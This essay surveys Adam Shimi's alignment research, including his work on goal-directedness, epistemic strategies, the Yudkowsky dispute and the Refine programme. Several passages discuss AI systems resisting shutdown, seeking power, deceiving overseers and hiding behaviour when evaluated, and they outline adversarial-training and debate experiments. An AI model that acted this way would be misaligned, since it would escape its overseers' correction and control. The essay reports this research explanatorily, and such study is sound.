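# Adam Shimi's independent alignment research and writing on how alignment research can produce knowledge

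## How did Adam Shimi become an independent alignment researcher, and what did the grant pay for?

Adam Shimi is a computer scientist who moved from the theory of distributed computing to AI alignment around 2020. He worked for a time on a personal research grant, and later joined the company Conjecture and ran a training programme called Refine. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the debate about it takes place outside journals, on the Alignment Forum, where Shimi became known. Researchers post their work and argue over it in the comments on this public website, which is linked to the older site LessWrong.

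Most of what Shimi posted was conceptual alignment research, which tries to clarify the problem and its possible solutions mainly through argument and theory rather than experiment. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Shimi divided the field into conceptual and applied halves. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* defines conceptual research differently, as the work that experiments and formal methods can't evaluate. Under that definition, a funder has no obvious way to tell after a year whether the money was well spent.

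Funders still pay for such work, and some of the people who do it have no university or company affiliation. They apply for a fixed sum and work alone or with informal collaborators. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant-making fund within the effective altruism movement, has supported many of them.

### The grant and the case for it

Shimi completed a PhD in distributed computing theory in 2020 at IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse. The field studies what separate computers can achieve together by exchanging messages. Shimi began moving into alignment the same year. LessWrong's topic page *Goal-Directedness* lists a post by Shimi from February 2020, and by June Shimi was studying goal-directedness with Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang. The group put its rougher ideas into a series called *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (2020). From the middle of the year Shimi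 also worked with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley.

The LTFF then gave Shimi $60,000, paid on 2 April 2021, for a year of independent research to help him move from theoretical computer science. It was one of 27 grants in a round worth about $1.65 million. The fund had spent $1.4 million in all of 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. The same round included $35,000 for John Wentworth, another independent researcher, who was already a close critic of Shimi's work.

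Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021). Hubinger was a guest manager in that round and took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Gleave first considered Shimi's existing writing, especially a January 2021 literature review on goal-directedness. He liked it as an introduction to the area and as an example of distillation, which means turning scattered research into something clear. He thought universities and corporate labs reward distillation too little, though he was less sure that so small a field needed much of it yet. Shimi planned to do more distillation and to formalise goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a formal definition that everybody accepted, but he expected the attempt to expose hidden assumptions and eventually lead to a more precise classification.

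However, Gleave was generally reluctant to fund long-term independent research and set "a fairly high bar" for it because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Three facts reassured him. Shimi had research experience from his doctorate and could probably make progress with little oversight. Hubinger was spending about an hour a week informally mentoring him, which gave some accountability and an outside view. And Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but was finding the search particularly difficult during the pandemic.

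The job search best explains the grant's purpose. Gleave thought it reasonable to support Shimi for a year while Shimi looked for a job, but he was not backing a career of solitary research. The other two reassurances are weaker. An hour a week is little supervision for someone new to a field, and experience in a discipline where proofs settle questions carries over only partly to one where researchers still dispute the basic terms.

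Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations between them. He noted, however, that they had appeared in reasonable conferences, including one at PODC, which he understood to be among the best venues in that field. A low citation count is also weak evidence against someone who had finished a doctorate the year before. Gleave wrote that he did not know the area well enough to judge the papers and had relied mainly on his impressions of Shimi's recent AI work. The decision therefore rested largely on one manager's reading of some forum posts, and he described Shimi's record in alignment as brief.

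### Why goals matter to arguments about risk

A system is goal-directed, roughly, when describing it as pursuing a goal captures its behaviour well. Many arguments for catastrophic risk from AI depend on this property. In a common version, a system with almost any goal has reason to stop people from shutting it down and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Alignment researchers call these convergent subgoals. The argument doesn't apply to a system that pursues no goal, so if engineers could build capable AI with little goal-directedness, some of the worst scenarios might not arise.

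The researcher Rohin Shah had raised that possibility in a series of posts in 2018 and 2019, and had shown why the standard mathematics does not settle it. Decision theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and model a rational agent as maximising the expected value of that number. But for any behaviour at all, one can write a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, so even a stone counts as a perfect maximiser. A future AI could therefore maximise some utility function without pursuing a goal in the sense that should worry anyone.

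Shimi wanted to make the vague concept of goal-directedness precise enough to reason with. MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion, and Nate Soares, who ran the institute, described its aim as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), Shimi wrote that the result could be a formula, a breakdown into simpler parts, a list of agreed examples, or a list of properties tied to the intuitions behind the word. In the same post, Shimi went through the main approaches to alignment and argued that each would benefit from a clearer concept. For example, people who inspect a model during training would know better what to look for, since a system that manipulates its overseers probably has to plan towards something.

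The literature review, which Shimi wrote with Collman and Campolo, collected what other authors had taken goal-directedness to involve and turned it into five tests for any proposed definition:

- The definition must restrict what counts as a goal, since the set of all utility functions is too large.
- Describing the system by its goal should predict its behaviour better than a mechanical description does, and the advantage should grow with goal-directedness.
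- A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
- It should pursue goals over longer timescales. This idea comes almost entirely from the alignment literature; psychologists and philosophers do not insist on it.
- It should move towards its goal more efficiently, but it need not be good at getting there. A poor chess player is still trying to win.

The test about prediction comes largely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. We can describe a thermostat set to 20 degrees by a mechanical rule (below 20 the heating goes on, above 20 it goes off) or by a goal (it wants the room at 20). In a cold room, both descriptions lead us to predict that the heating will run. If someone puts a bag of ice next to the sensor, the rule lets us predict correctly that the heating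 will stay on and the room will overheat. The goal description leads to the wrong prediction until we add that the thermostat "believes" the room is cold, and by then it is no shorter than the rule, so it has almost no advantage.

A strong chess program is far more goal-directed than the thermostat on this test. Its mechanical description is so enormous that no human could use it to forecast a game, but anyone who assumes the program is trying to win can predict at once that it will avoid terrible moves and probably beat them. Dennett himself counted thermostats among the systems with beliefs and desires, which shows a gap in the idea, since he never said exactly how much better the prediction has to be or how to weigh accuracy against effort.

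### The backward approach and the formulas

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, commented on the review and objected to its method of collecting what people say about goals. He preferred to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work and, if none exists, to count that against the arguments. Shimi replied that it would be hard to prove that no such definition exists. It seemed better to him to formalise the cluster of ideas that people already had in mind and then see whether the arguments still worked.

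A day after the review, Shimi published a post against the approach Kokotajlo favoured, which Shimi called the "backward approach". The post described an attempt to work backwards from a well-known paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argues that any advanced AI would have certain drives, such as a drive to improve itself. His argument relies on the idea that a system with a goal does things that help it reach the goal, which is the same intuition the attempt was meant to define. Shimi found this circularity in every such argument, and concluded that the work should start with a definition, then check it against intuitions, and only then check it against the arguments about risk.

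Richard Ngo replied that there might be no fundamental property to find, just as there is none for "table" or "democracy", and that one could only pick out traits useful to group together. Shimi conceded that the distinction between forward and backward had "felt shakier by the day", but he still wanted to find a core concept first and then fit it to alignment.

The main attempt at formulas came in March 2021. Shimi imagined having access to everything a system would do in every one of a finite set of environments, and defined a goal as a set of target states in each. To keep out empty goals of the kind Shah had described, a goal had to be simpler than the system itself, in the sense that a shorter program could specify it. Each goal then received four scores between 0 and 1:

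- simplicity or complexity, from the length of the shortest program for the goal;
- generalisation, the share of starting points from which the system reaches the goal, with a deduction if random moves would reach it too;
- efficiency, the number of steps an optimal system would need divided by the number this system takes, so that 12 steps where 6 would do scores 0.5;
- explainability, based on how closely the system's choices match those that a system trained to reach the goal would value.

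Shimi called these numbers "sufficient statistics", a technical term for a summary that leaves out nothing relevant. Wentworth pointed out that the post gave no argument for this, and then found a fault in the explainability score, which compares the value of the chosen action with the value of the best one, as a fraction of the best. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, the shortfall is 0.2. Adding 90 to the value of every action changes nobody's preferences, but the values become 100 and 98, and the shortfall drops to 0.02. The goal appears to explain the behaviour ten times better, even though both are the same as before.

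Wentworth argued more generally that if several formulas look equally plausible, the researcher has found only a proxy for the concept and does not yet understand it. Shimi agreed after a private conversation, and set out to find arguments that would leave only one possible formula. Another reader asked how the scores related to safety at all. Shimi answered tentatively that a system with one goal that generalised far better than any other was probably more at risk of the problems Shah had described.

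### What the programme delivered

The review, the post against the backward approach and the March formulas all came before the LTFF's payout date. They were work the fund could judge Shimi on, or work already under way, rather than products of the grant year. The topic page lists three more posts under Shimi's name after April 2021, all from August. One reviews *Agents and Devices*, a paper by other researchers. In the other two, Shimi retracts much of the earlier argument.

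In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi wrote of the backward approach, "In summary, I was wrong", and thanked Wentworth for pressing the point. The January post did not account for how the uses of a concept constrain its definition. If goal-directedness is to explain convergent subgoals, then a system with very little of it should not have them. If people mean to build AI that acts on its supervisor's approval as a safer alternative to a pure maximiser, then a definition should rate that AI as less goal-directed than the maximiser. Shimi shared this last intuition but could not yet argue for it convincingly. Neglecting such uses had wasted time because there was no way to tell whether a digression was relevant, and because whole lines of research had gone unnoticed.

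A day later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021), Shimi called the previous year's ideas about behaviour "confused and confusing" and restated them. Shimi now emphasised the range of things a goal-directed system might do, though checking whether a real system belonged in that range would probably require looking inside it. One reader objected that such a system could imitate any behaviour for a while in order to deceive. Shimi thought it would have to act on its goal eventually, but was unsure whether anyone could detect the deception before then.

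The most useful result was the review. Mark Xu, working at MIRI under Hubinger's guidance, used its five properties to describe the behavioural side of goal-directedness in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), then developed an account of how a system represents and uses its goal internally. The review was therefore used in later work, but by someone with a close connection to Shimi, since Hubinger mentored them both. The programme did not produce a definition of goal-directedness, so it never reached its original question of whether the arguments about risk hold once one knows what a goal is. A computable formal measure came later, from researchers at Imperial College London, Oxford, the London Initiative for Safe AI and Google DeepMind. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues gave algorithms for scoring a system against a known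 utility function or a whole class of them.

As Gleave had roughly predicted, the work produced no agreed formalism but made some assumptions explicit. Several of these were Shimi's own assumptions about how to do the research. Shimi spent much of the following autumn writing about epistemic strategies, or ways of producing knowledge, instead of goals.

Wentworth later asked for a retrospective on the "old goal-deconfusion stuff". Shimi replied that he could probably write one "with a bit of rereading", and asked what would interest Wentworth. Wentworth wanted to know what Shimi had done right and wrong in methodology and epistemology, and what advice Shimi would now give someone who produced similar work. No answer from Shimi appears under the post or among the later entries in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, and there seems to be no public retrospective. The two posts from August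 2021 come closest to one, but they predate Wentworth's question.

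## How can researchers learn about a problem that has not appeared yet?

By the autumn of 2021 Shimi had retracted much of the work on goal-directedness and turned to the methods behind such research. An essay from that year, on solving problems before they appear, set out the new direction. It starts with a thought experiment about curing a disease that nobody has caught yet. Doctors have no patients to examine, collect data from or try drugs on. Shimi thought alignment looked even more hopeless, because the technology that would cause the problem, AI at or above human level, did not exist either.

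### Why the usual methods lose their guarantees

The main epistemic strategy, or way of producing knowledge, in science is to make a claim about the world and then check it. The check can be very indirect. Astronomers infer black holes from the light of matter falling in and from the gravitational waves of mergers, but the black holes already exist for them to study. Engineers more often tinker, which means they build the best solution they can think of, see how it fails, fix it and try again.

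Neither strategy transfers directly to alignment. A researcher in 2021 could run experiments on a language model or solve a toy version of the problem, but could apply the results to human-level AI only by analogy or extrapolation. Tinkering is also difficult because a sufficiently dangerous system might leave people only one chance to get the solution right.

Shimi argues that the methods of science and engineering work so well elsewhere that people can use them without thinking about why they work, but that alignment researchers have to think about why. Since no single strategy is reliable enough, these researchers should use every one they can find and say openly which they are using. An earlier draft concluded that science and engineering could do nothing for alignment. Shimi dropped that conclusion, which was not the intended point, and wrote that people should take inspiration from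 both fields.

Shimi thinks this also explains why people misread conceptual work. Someone used to experiments sees a forum post without data or formulas, decides that its method is strange, and often criticizes it for that without addressing the argument. Shimi also saw the opposite mistake. Some machine-learning researchers assume that an experiment must be useful for alignment because it looks like normal science, and they may end up only making AI more capable. And some critics who favor conceptual work reject applied research merely because it uses current models.

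### Borrowing from theoretical computer science

Shimi's examples of other strategies come from theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can and cannot solve and how efficiently. One concerns convergent subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that these help with a wide range of goals, and Alex Turner and colleagues proved versions of the claim mathematically.

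In a small example of such a proof, a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The four outcomes have different values. Across all the ways of assigning those values to the outcomes, shutting down is best in a quarter of cases and staying on is best in the other three quarters. Turner's theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments with the right symmetries.

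Shimi compared the result to smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating resources, is fast in practice even though its running time grows exponentially on some inputs. They showed that those inputs are so rare that a little random noise almost always turns them into easy ones. Goals that give a system no reason to seek power are similarly rare, so a designer who aims for one and misses slightly will probably end up with a goal that gives the system such a reason.

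The comparison also shows where the counting argument is weak. Nobody picks goals for AI at random, and neither Bostrom nor Turner claimed to know how people do pick them. If engineers' methods happen to favour the rare safe goals, the argument becomes much weaker.

Another example is Goodhart's law. When people optimise a measure of what they want, the measure tends to stop matching what they want. Critics object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the measure to miss. Shimi answered with a reduction, a standard move in the field. If running 5 kilometres is impossible for someone, so is a marathon, and if a fixed target is hard to specify, a moving one should be at least as hard. He admitted that people dispute whether the moving target is harder. They have reason to, since values that drifted towards whatever the AI delivered would be easier to satisfy.

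Shimi also defended Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's competence does not determine its goals, as a filter for arguments. The thesis lets a researcher reject any argument that AI will be safe simply because it will be clever enough to understand what people want. Complexity theorists can similarly discard many attempted proofs quickly, because they have proved that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The orthogonality thesis can be a useful filter even if it is not literally true of every goal.

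Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, doubted that any of this set alignment apart. He wrote that neuroscientists do not know the right questions either, and that they choose experiments using philosophy, simple models and a sense of beauty. They also argue about whether their laboratory tasks reveal anything about how the brain works. Shimi agreed that nearly every discipline uses more strategies than textbooks admit, but thought alignment was still unusual because neither the problem nor the technology existed yet. He thought the closest comparison was trying to cure a neurological disease with access only to the brains of distant evolutionary ancestors.

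Shai is right to reject any sharp contrast between alignment and normal science, but a narrower difference remains. A neuroscientist with a doubtful model can eventually compare it with a brain.

### One argument taken apart

Shimi then wrote a series of posts that each took one piece of alignment research and reconstructed how it was supposed to produce knowledge. In one post, Shimi examined Steve Byrnes's claim that every alignment proposal must involve a trade-off between safety and capability. Byrnes wanted to change how people criticise proposals. If trade-offs are unavoidable, finding one is no reason to reject a proposal, and it is more useful to ask how bad the trade-off is and how to reduce it.

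Byrnes supported the claim with examples. More testing before release makes a system safer but takes time and money. Human supervision slows the system down and limits it to plans it can justify to people. Restricting its access to the internet, money or computing power makes it less capable, and so does requiring it to follow laws and customs.

Shimi pointed out that a list of examples is a poor way to prove that something is unavoidable, because the author may have picked convenient ones. He found a better argument implied in Byrnes's list. The examples are places where a trade-off could arise in any proposal, so Byrnes needed only to show that at least some of these trade-offs always do arise. Byrnes had stated this without arguing for it.

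To fill the gap Shimi used a method from distributed computing, the subject of his doctorate. Researchers who want to prove a task impossible often alternate between trying to do it and trying to show why each attempt fails. Here the task is to find a proposal without a trade-off, which Shimi took to mean one where everybody agrees that no further safety measures are worthwhile. He found two ways that could happen:

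- The measures might be useless, for example because the AI is so good at deception that no test would catch it. But then cautious people would say that nobody should release it, and that is a trade-off too.
- Everyone might already be certain that the system is safe. Shimi thought this wildly improbable.

Laying out the steps of the argument lets critics see where it could fail. The examples might all come from one kind of proposal, there might be a third way to avoid a trade-off, or a real proposal might fit one of the two already listed. Shimi did not regard the result as a proof, since nobody could define the terms precisely enough. The repair also has a problem, because Shimi counts a trade-off as absent only when everyone agrees. The argument therefore shows mainly that people will disagree about how much safety is enough, whereas Byrnes made a harder-to-establish claim about the proposals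 themselves.

### What experiments on weaker models can teach

The post on Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs machine-learning experiments for alignment, shows that Shimi took such work seriously. It draws on conversations with Buck Shlegeris, who helped run Redwood. Shlegeris started from techniques that might one day align a very capable system, whereas Shimi had expected Redwood to start from a danger such as deception and study a simpler version of it.

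Redwood was working on a form of adversarial training. An adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, an overseer judges the model's responses, and the model learns from the failures. The full version needs an adversary and an overseer more capable than anyone could then train, so Redwood used people for both roles. It also chose the easier task of stopping a language model from writing story continuations in which someone is injured. Its researchers trained a classifier to recognise injuries, then had the system generate many continuations and discard the ones the classifier rejected.

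This task gives engineers practice with the parts of the technique that current technology can handle. Success does not show that the technique would align a powerful AI, and Shimi did not claim that it would. Failure can be more informative, because a difficulty that appears even when capable humans fill the missing roles may be a problem with the technique itself. In experiments on debate, where two sides argue before a judge and the honest side is supposed to win, researchers used human debaters and found a dishonest strategy that the honest side struggled to answer. They then changed the rules to discourage it.

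Shimi usually ended these posts by listing ways the strategy could fail, but he found it hard to say where this one would. A reader suggested that a group could keep trying variations on the same slightly wrong idea. Substituting humans is another weak point, because a team that uses human overseers learns little about how to oversee a system whose work no human can follow, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

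### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Shimi defended many approaches to alignment, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought nearly all of them were failing. On 11 November 2021, MIRI (2021) published *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat between Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous guests. He called the situation "incredibly grim". He expected competitors to be between three months and two years behind whoever first built a dangerously capable AI. In that time the first group would have to align a system powerful enough to stop the others, which he thought was too hard technically. He described much existing alignment work as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

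Shimi responded with what he called a rant. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built by extending current machine-learning methods, was impossible. According to Shimi, almost nobody outside MIRI's core believed this, and nobody had ever given a good argument for it. He compared the situation to the founders of cancer research deciding that biological experiments could never help, insisting on a very abstract mathematical theory, finding the theory too difficult and declaring cancer incurable. Shimi also thought MIRI's reputation was doing practical harm. He had mentored three people who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute.

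Several commenters disputed the description of Yudkowsky's view. One thought he meant that people would almost certainly fail to align such systems, not that nobody could. Another changed the medical comparison, likening Yudkowsky to someone who worries about ageing while people keep offering him cancer treatments. The same commenter gave little weight to the majority Shimi cited, since most machine-learning researchers did not take alignment seriously either.

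Shimi listed work he found promising, including research by Wentworth, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky also thought well of much of it. Hubinger worked at MIRI, and Yudkowsky had named Christiano and Armstrong as doing unusually good work. So the two sides roughly agreed about which research was better, but disagreed about whether even the best of it was close to enough.

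A commenter called Vaniver gave the clearest reason why progress might not lead to a solution. Someone who wants to build a bridge to the moon can develop stronger metals and build taller towers, but no metal will make the bridge possible because the moon moves relative to the earth. This answers Shimi's complaint that the pessimists ignored real advances, but it does not establish that prosaic alignment is like the bridge. To establish that, Yudkowsky would have had to identify an obstacle equivalent to the moon's motion and show that no method based on current machine learning could deal with it.

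Shimi later apologised for comments that had been "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable", and he added a warning to his original comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that it "fails on a lot of points". He had read Yudkowsky as accusing other researchers of only pretending to care about alignment. He now thought Yudkowsky meant that their work could be new and interesting without bringing a solution much closer. Shimi maintained that there were real underlying issues. One reader regretted the apology, calling it "an unhealthy obeisance".

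### A more sympathetic reading

Shimi afterwards went back through Yudkowsky's writing from 2007 onwards to work out how Yudkowsky could be so confident without making testable predictions. In the resulting post, Shimi deliberately avoids criticism and tries to state Yudkowsky's position as strongly as possible.

Yudkowsky distrusts extrapolating trends without understanding their causes. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, depends partly on how fast human engineers think. If AI systems took over the engineering, that cause would change, and the past trend would no longer be a good guide. Deep knowledge, in Yudkowsky's sense, concerns the causes behind trends. It rarely allows precise forecasts, but it can rule things out, as a physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its parts.

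This made sense of exchanges in which Christiano and others kept asking for predictions while Yudkowsky kept explaining why their plans would fail. On Shimi's reading, the sign of deep knowledge is compression, meaning that most of what someone knows about a subject can be recovered from a few simple principles. Albert Einstein could narrow down the possible theories of gravity before the decisive observations because he knew from other physical laws what such laws tend to look like.

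It is hard to tell when someone has such knowledge. Physicists trust thermodynamics because it has passed many exact tests, and Yudkowsky conceded that if his case were that strong, there would be no debate. Compression is weaker evidence, since a simple theory can fit the known facts and still fail on new ones. Shimi's reconstruction makes Yudkowsky's confidence easier to understand, but it gives outsiders little help in deciding whether to share that confidence.

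### Lessons from the history of science

By early 2022 Shimi was so busy applying these ideas to immediate problems that he had no time to improve them. He set aside two months for training and recorded it in a sequence of seven posts, *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*. In one post, he credits an analogy with helping to found thermodynamics. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared heat driving an engine to water falling over a wheel. Although he mistook heat for a fluid, he correctly concluded that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. An analogy can lead to knowledge even when part of it is false, which is encouraging for alignment research because the field depends on analogies. Later physicists, however, could use real engines to find out which part of the analogy to keep.

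After joining Conjecture, Shimi also argued in *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* that physics owes its success partly to the genius of physicists and partly to problems that are unusually easy to learn about. Researchers who copy its methods in other fields may lack the conditions that made those methods work. He wanted to describe which strategies suit which conditions, so that alignment researchers could choose among them deliberately.

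### How the premise has held up

The 2021 essay's assumption that nobody could experiment on the problem itself is now only partly true. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) distinguishes evaluating existing models, which researchers can test directly, from forecasting future ones, whose properties they have to infer.

This is ordinary experimental science. The researchers had a hypothesis about a kind of misalignment, created a situation where it would appear, and measured it in a real model. Others can change the training and see whether the effect shrinks. Shimi thought this kind of tinkering was impossible to do directly. In the thought experiment's terms, doctors now have patients with what may be an early form of the disease.

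Researchers still don't have the later form of the problem to study. The 2024 paper also warns that risks from misaligned AI may be harder to evaluate than risks from human misuse, and perhaps impossible. A much more capable system might recognise an experiment and hide what it would otherwise do, so a method that works on current models could give false reassurance. Experiments on weaker models also don't remove the worry that people may get only one chance with a dangerous one.

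Yudkowsky's warning about trends also applies here. Even if some change in training made every model so far behave better, researchers could not assume it would do the same for far more capable systems. They would need to know why the change works and have some reason to think the same cause will still operate in those systems.

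## Can a training programme produce independent researchers?

Conjecture, a venture-backed London start-up that aimed to scale up alignment research, launched publicly in April 2022. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, and its announcement listed Shimi as one of several formerly independent researchers on the early staff.

Within a week or so, Shimi opened applications for Refine, a paid three-month programme for people wanting to develop their own ideas in conceptual alignment research. He explained why in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach looked to him like a full solution, so he wanted many more people to attack the problem from different angles. He saw three obstacles to this.

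One obstacle was that newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and picked up their way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge, which made it hard to try anything very different later. Many people also wrongly thought they had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning, although a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics. Finally, anyone who started alone got almost no feedback. The Alignment Forum provided little even for established researchers, and the main alternative was to ask other researchers directly, but beginners usually didn't know any.

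The LTFF had raised a similar worry about isolation when it funded Shimi in 2021. It also paid for Refine.

### How Refine worked

Shimi modelled the programme on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator, which help founders develop their own projects. He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the investor Paul Graham uses for founders who keep finding new ways around a difficulty. His second criterion was access to strange ideas, and his last was understanding of alignment.

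He chose five people: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had close contact with the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Linsefors had earlier started AI Safety Camp, another programme for newcomers.

The cohort ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's offices. Participants began with a reading group on five posts by researchers who disagree about what the problem is. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science and a week on how people come to know anything about alignment. The remaining ten weeks were a loop:

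- A participant brought an idea, and the group discussed its assumptions, its limits and whatever was interesting about the way it failed.
- If the discussion opened up a promising direction, the participant followed it and came back.
- If not, the participant wrote the idea up and started on another one.

At the end, Shimi would help participants apply for grants or jobs. Five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

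Shimi was the only mentor. He thought that a generalist, who could see merits and faults in almost any approach, would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist who needed people to work on their own agenda. That is doubtful, because much of the material for the first two weeks was Shimi's own essays, including his account of why alignment is hard. Participants may have absorbed his assumptions instead of someone else's.

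### Productive mistakes and epistemological vigilance

Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, borrowed an idea from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". A productive mistake is a wrong idea whose failure teaches something useful about the problem. Copernicus's sun-centred model of the planets at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's older one. An astronomer who judged it by accuracy alone would have rejected its correct claim that the planets orbit the sun.

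Shimi also argued for variety among researchers, because any one way of looking at a problem reveals less and less new evidence. Ten researchers with different approaches should therefore find more than ten copies of the best one. He expected every current alignment proposal to prove insufficient on its own, but he still wanted more work on many of them.

One reader of *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* pointed out that many worthless ideas also looked worthless at the start, and asked whether anybody could have recognised the valuable ones at the time. Historians can call a mistake productive if it helped to solve any problem, whereas alignment researchers have one particular problem to solve. Another worry was that people who aim at being different may give up careful thinking too early, when ideally many people would think carefully and end up in different places. Refine ran this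 risk because Shimi selected people partly for their unusual ideas.

The other main idea, epistemological vigilance, was stricter. It means checking whether the assumptions behind a familiar way of gaining knowledge still hold. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi (2022) took the term from three French sociologists, Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who had taken it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. Shimi listed six assumptions that may fail in alignment. Two of them, that researchers can study the thing itself and can safely try again after a failure, were already in the 2021 essay about the disease nobody has caught. The others are that the problem has known limits, that present behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour, that researchers can study a system in isolation, and that it responds straightforwardly to interventions.

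Cryptography shows why the assumption about limits matters. Cryptographers usually prove a system secure against attackers who can do only a limited amount of computation, and the standard guarantees fail against an attacker without that limit. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi argued that nobody had found a useful limit on how strongly a future AI could act on the world. Researchers can look for a real limit, find a way to impose one, or try to solve the problem without one, but they shouldn't assume a limit just because it makes a proof work. Shimi was willing to debate whether any of the six assumptions holds after all, but he wanted to prevent people from relying on them without noticing.

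A beginner could easily find these two lessons hard to combine, because vigilance gives you reasons to reject almost any new idea, while the first lesson is to keep some ideas that deserve rejection. The ten-week loop was meant to teach people to do both, but its success depended heavily on Shimi's judgement about which failures were worth pursuing.

### The result

Shimi published the outcome in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that November, a few weeks after the cohort finished. The target had been to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", comparable to Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes. Of the five participants:

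- two were pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches;
- one was still working out an idea;
- one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping the research community to grow;
- one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 and wrote that Conjecture planned no further cohorts.

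Shimi was pleased with much else about Refine. The participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem. He noted that some participants had already been working on alignment before they arrived, and that other feedback was negative. He did not publish the five evaluators' individual verdicts.

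The number of posts is a poor measure of whether Refine met its target. LessWrong's *Refine* page, which may be incomplete, lists 19 posts credited to individual participants, 15 of them by Bricman or Chin. Some set out new proposals, but others summarise a course or introduce newcomers to the field.

### Shimi's diagnosis

Shimi blamed a general failure to organise the programme around its goal. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and by rationalists, the community around LessWrong, so his applicants were alike in many ways and unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, had recruited a more varied group but also had trouble reaching social scientists.

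The selection process was also too loose. To produce people who work independently straight after a programme, Shimi now thought, organisers have to select hard for four traits. Candidates should

- want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible;
- be able to tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research;
- generate their own ideas;
- be able to make mistakes and change their minds.

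Most participants did well on these overall, but each had at least one to improve. The second trait had not been among Refine's original criteria, although Shimi had thought about the problem. In July he had quoted a passage by the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb about people who work for years without visible results and lose the respect of those around them. Because constant judgement makes that worse, Shimi had decided to evaluate people only when choosing them and after the programme, and to support them while it ran.

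Finally, he criticised the teaching. Participants had mostly discussed his ideas and received comments on their own. He now thought they should have begun with a broad survey of existing work, a determined attempt to find holes in their picture of alignment, and exercises such as mapping out how a piece of research could lead to a solution. They eventually understood the problem well, but if they had done so sooner, he would have spent less time translating their ideas into a relevant form.

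These remedies are hard to combine. A sociologist recruited from outside the community is less likely to want to work on conceptual alignment immediately. And a tour of existing work teaches newcomers more of the established ways of thinking that Refine was supposed to protect them from. Shimi may have been right both times, in which case there is a trade-off between getting people to do relevant work quickly and getting them to do something new.

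Shimi also came to doubt whether training independent researchers was the right goal, because it leaves the next generation to work out what has to be done to solve alignment. He thought that might be sensible if there were decades left, or for somebody with no ideas of their own, but he had a plan, which his epistemology team at Conjecture was pursuing. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it.

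### How much five people can show

The 0 out of 5 is more believable than most self-assessments because it reflected badly on the person who made it. But it rests on his opinion alone of what counts as radically different, only weeks after a three-month programme, and the researchers he named as models had spent much longer developing their agendas. The sample is also very small. If each participant independently had a one in five chance of becoming such a researcher, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A programme with that success rate would be extraordinarily good, given how few such researchers there are, yet its organiser could easily have closed it after the first attempt. The result is strong evidence against the most optimistic expectations, since a programme that worked for half its participants would produce none only about 3% of the time.

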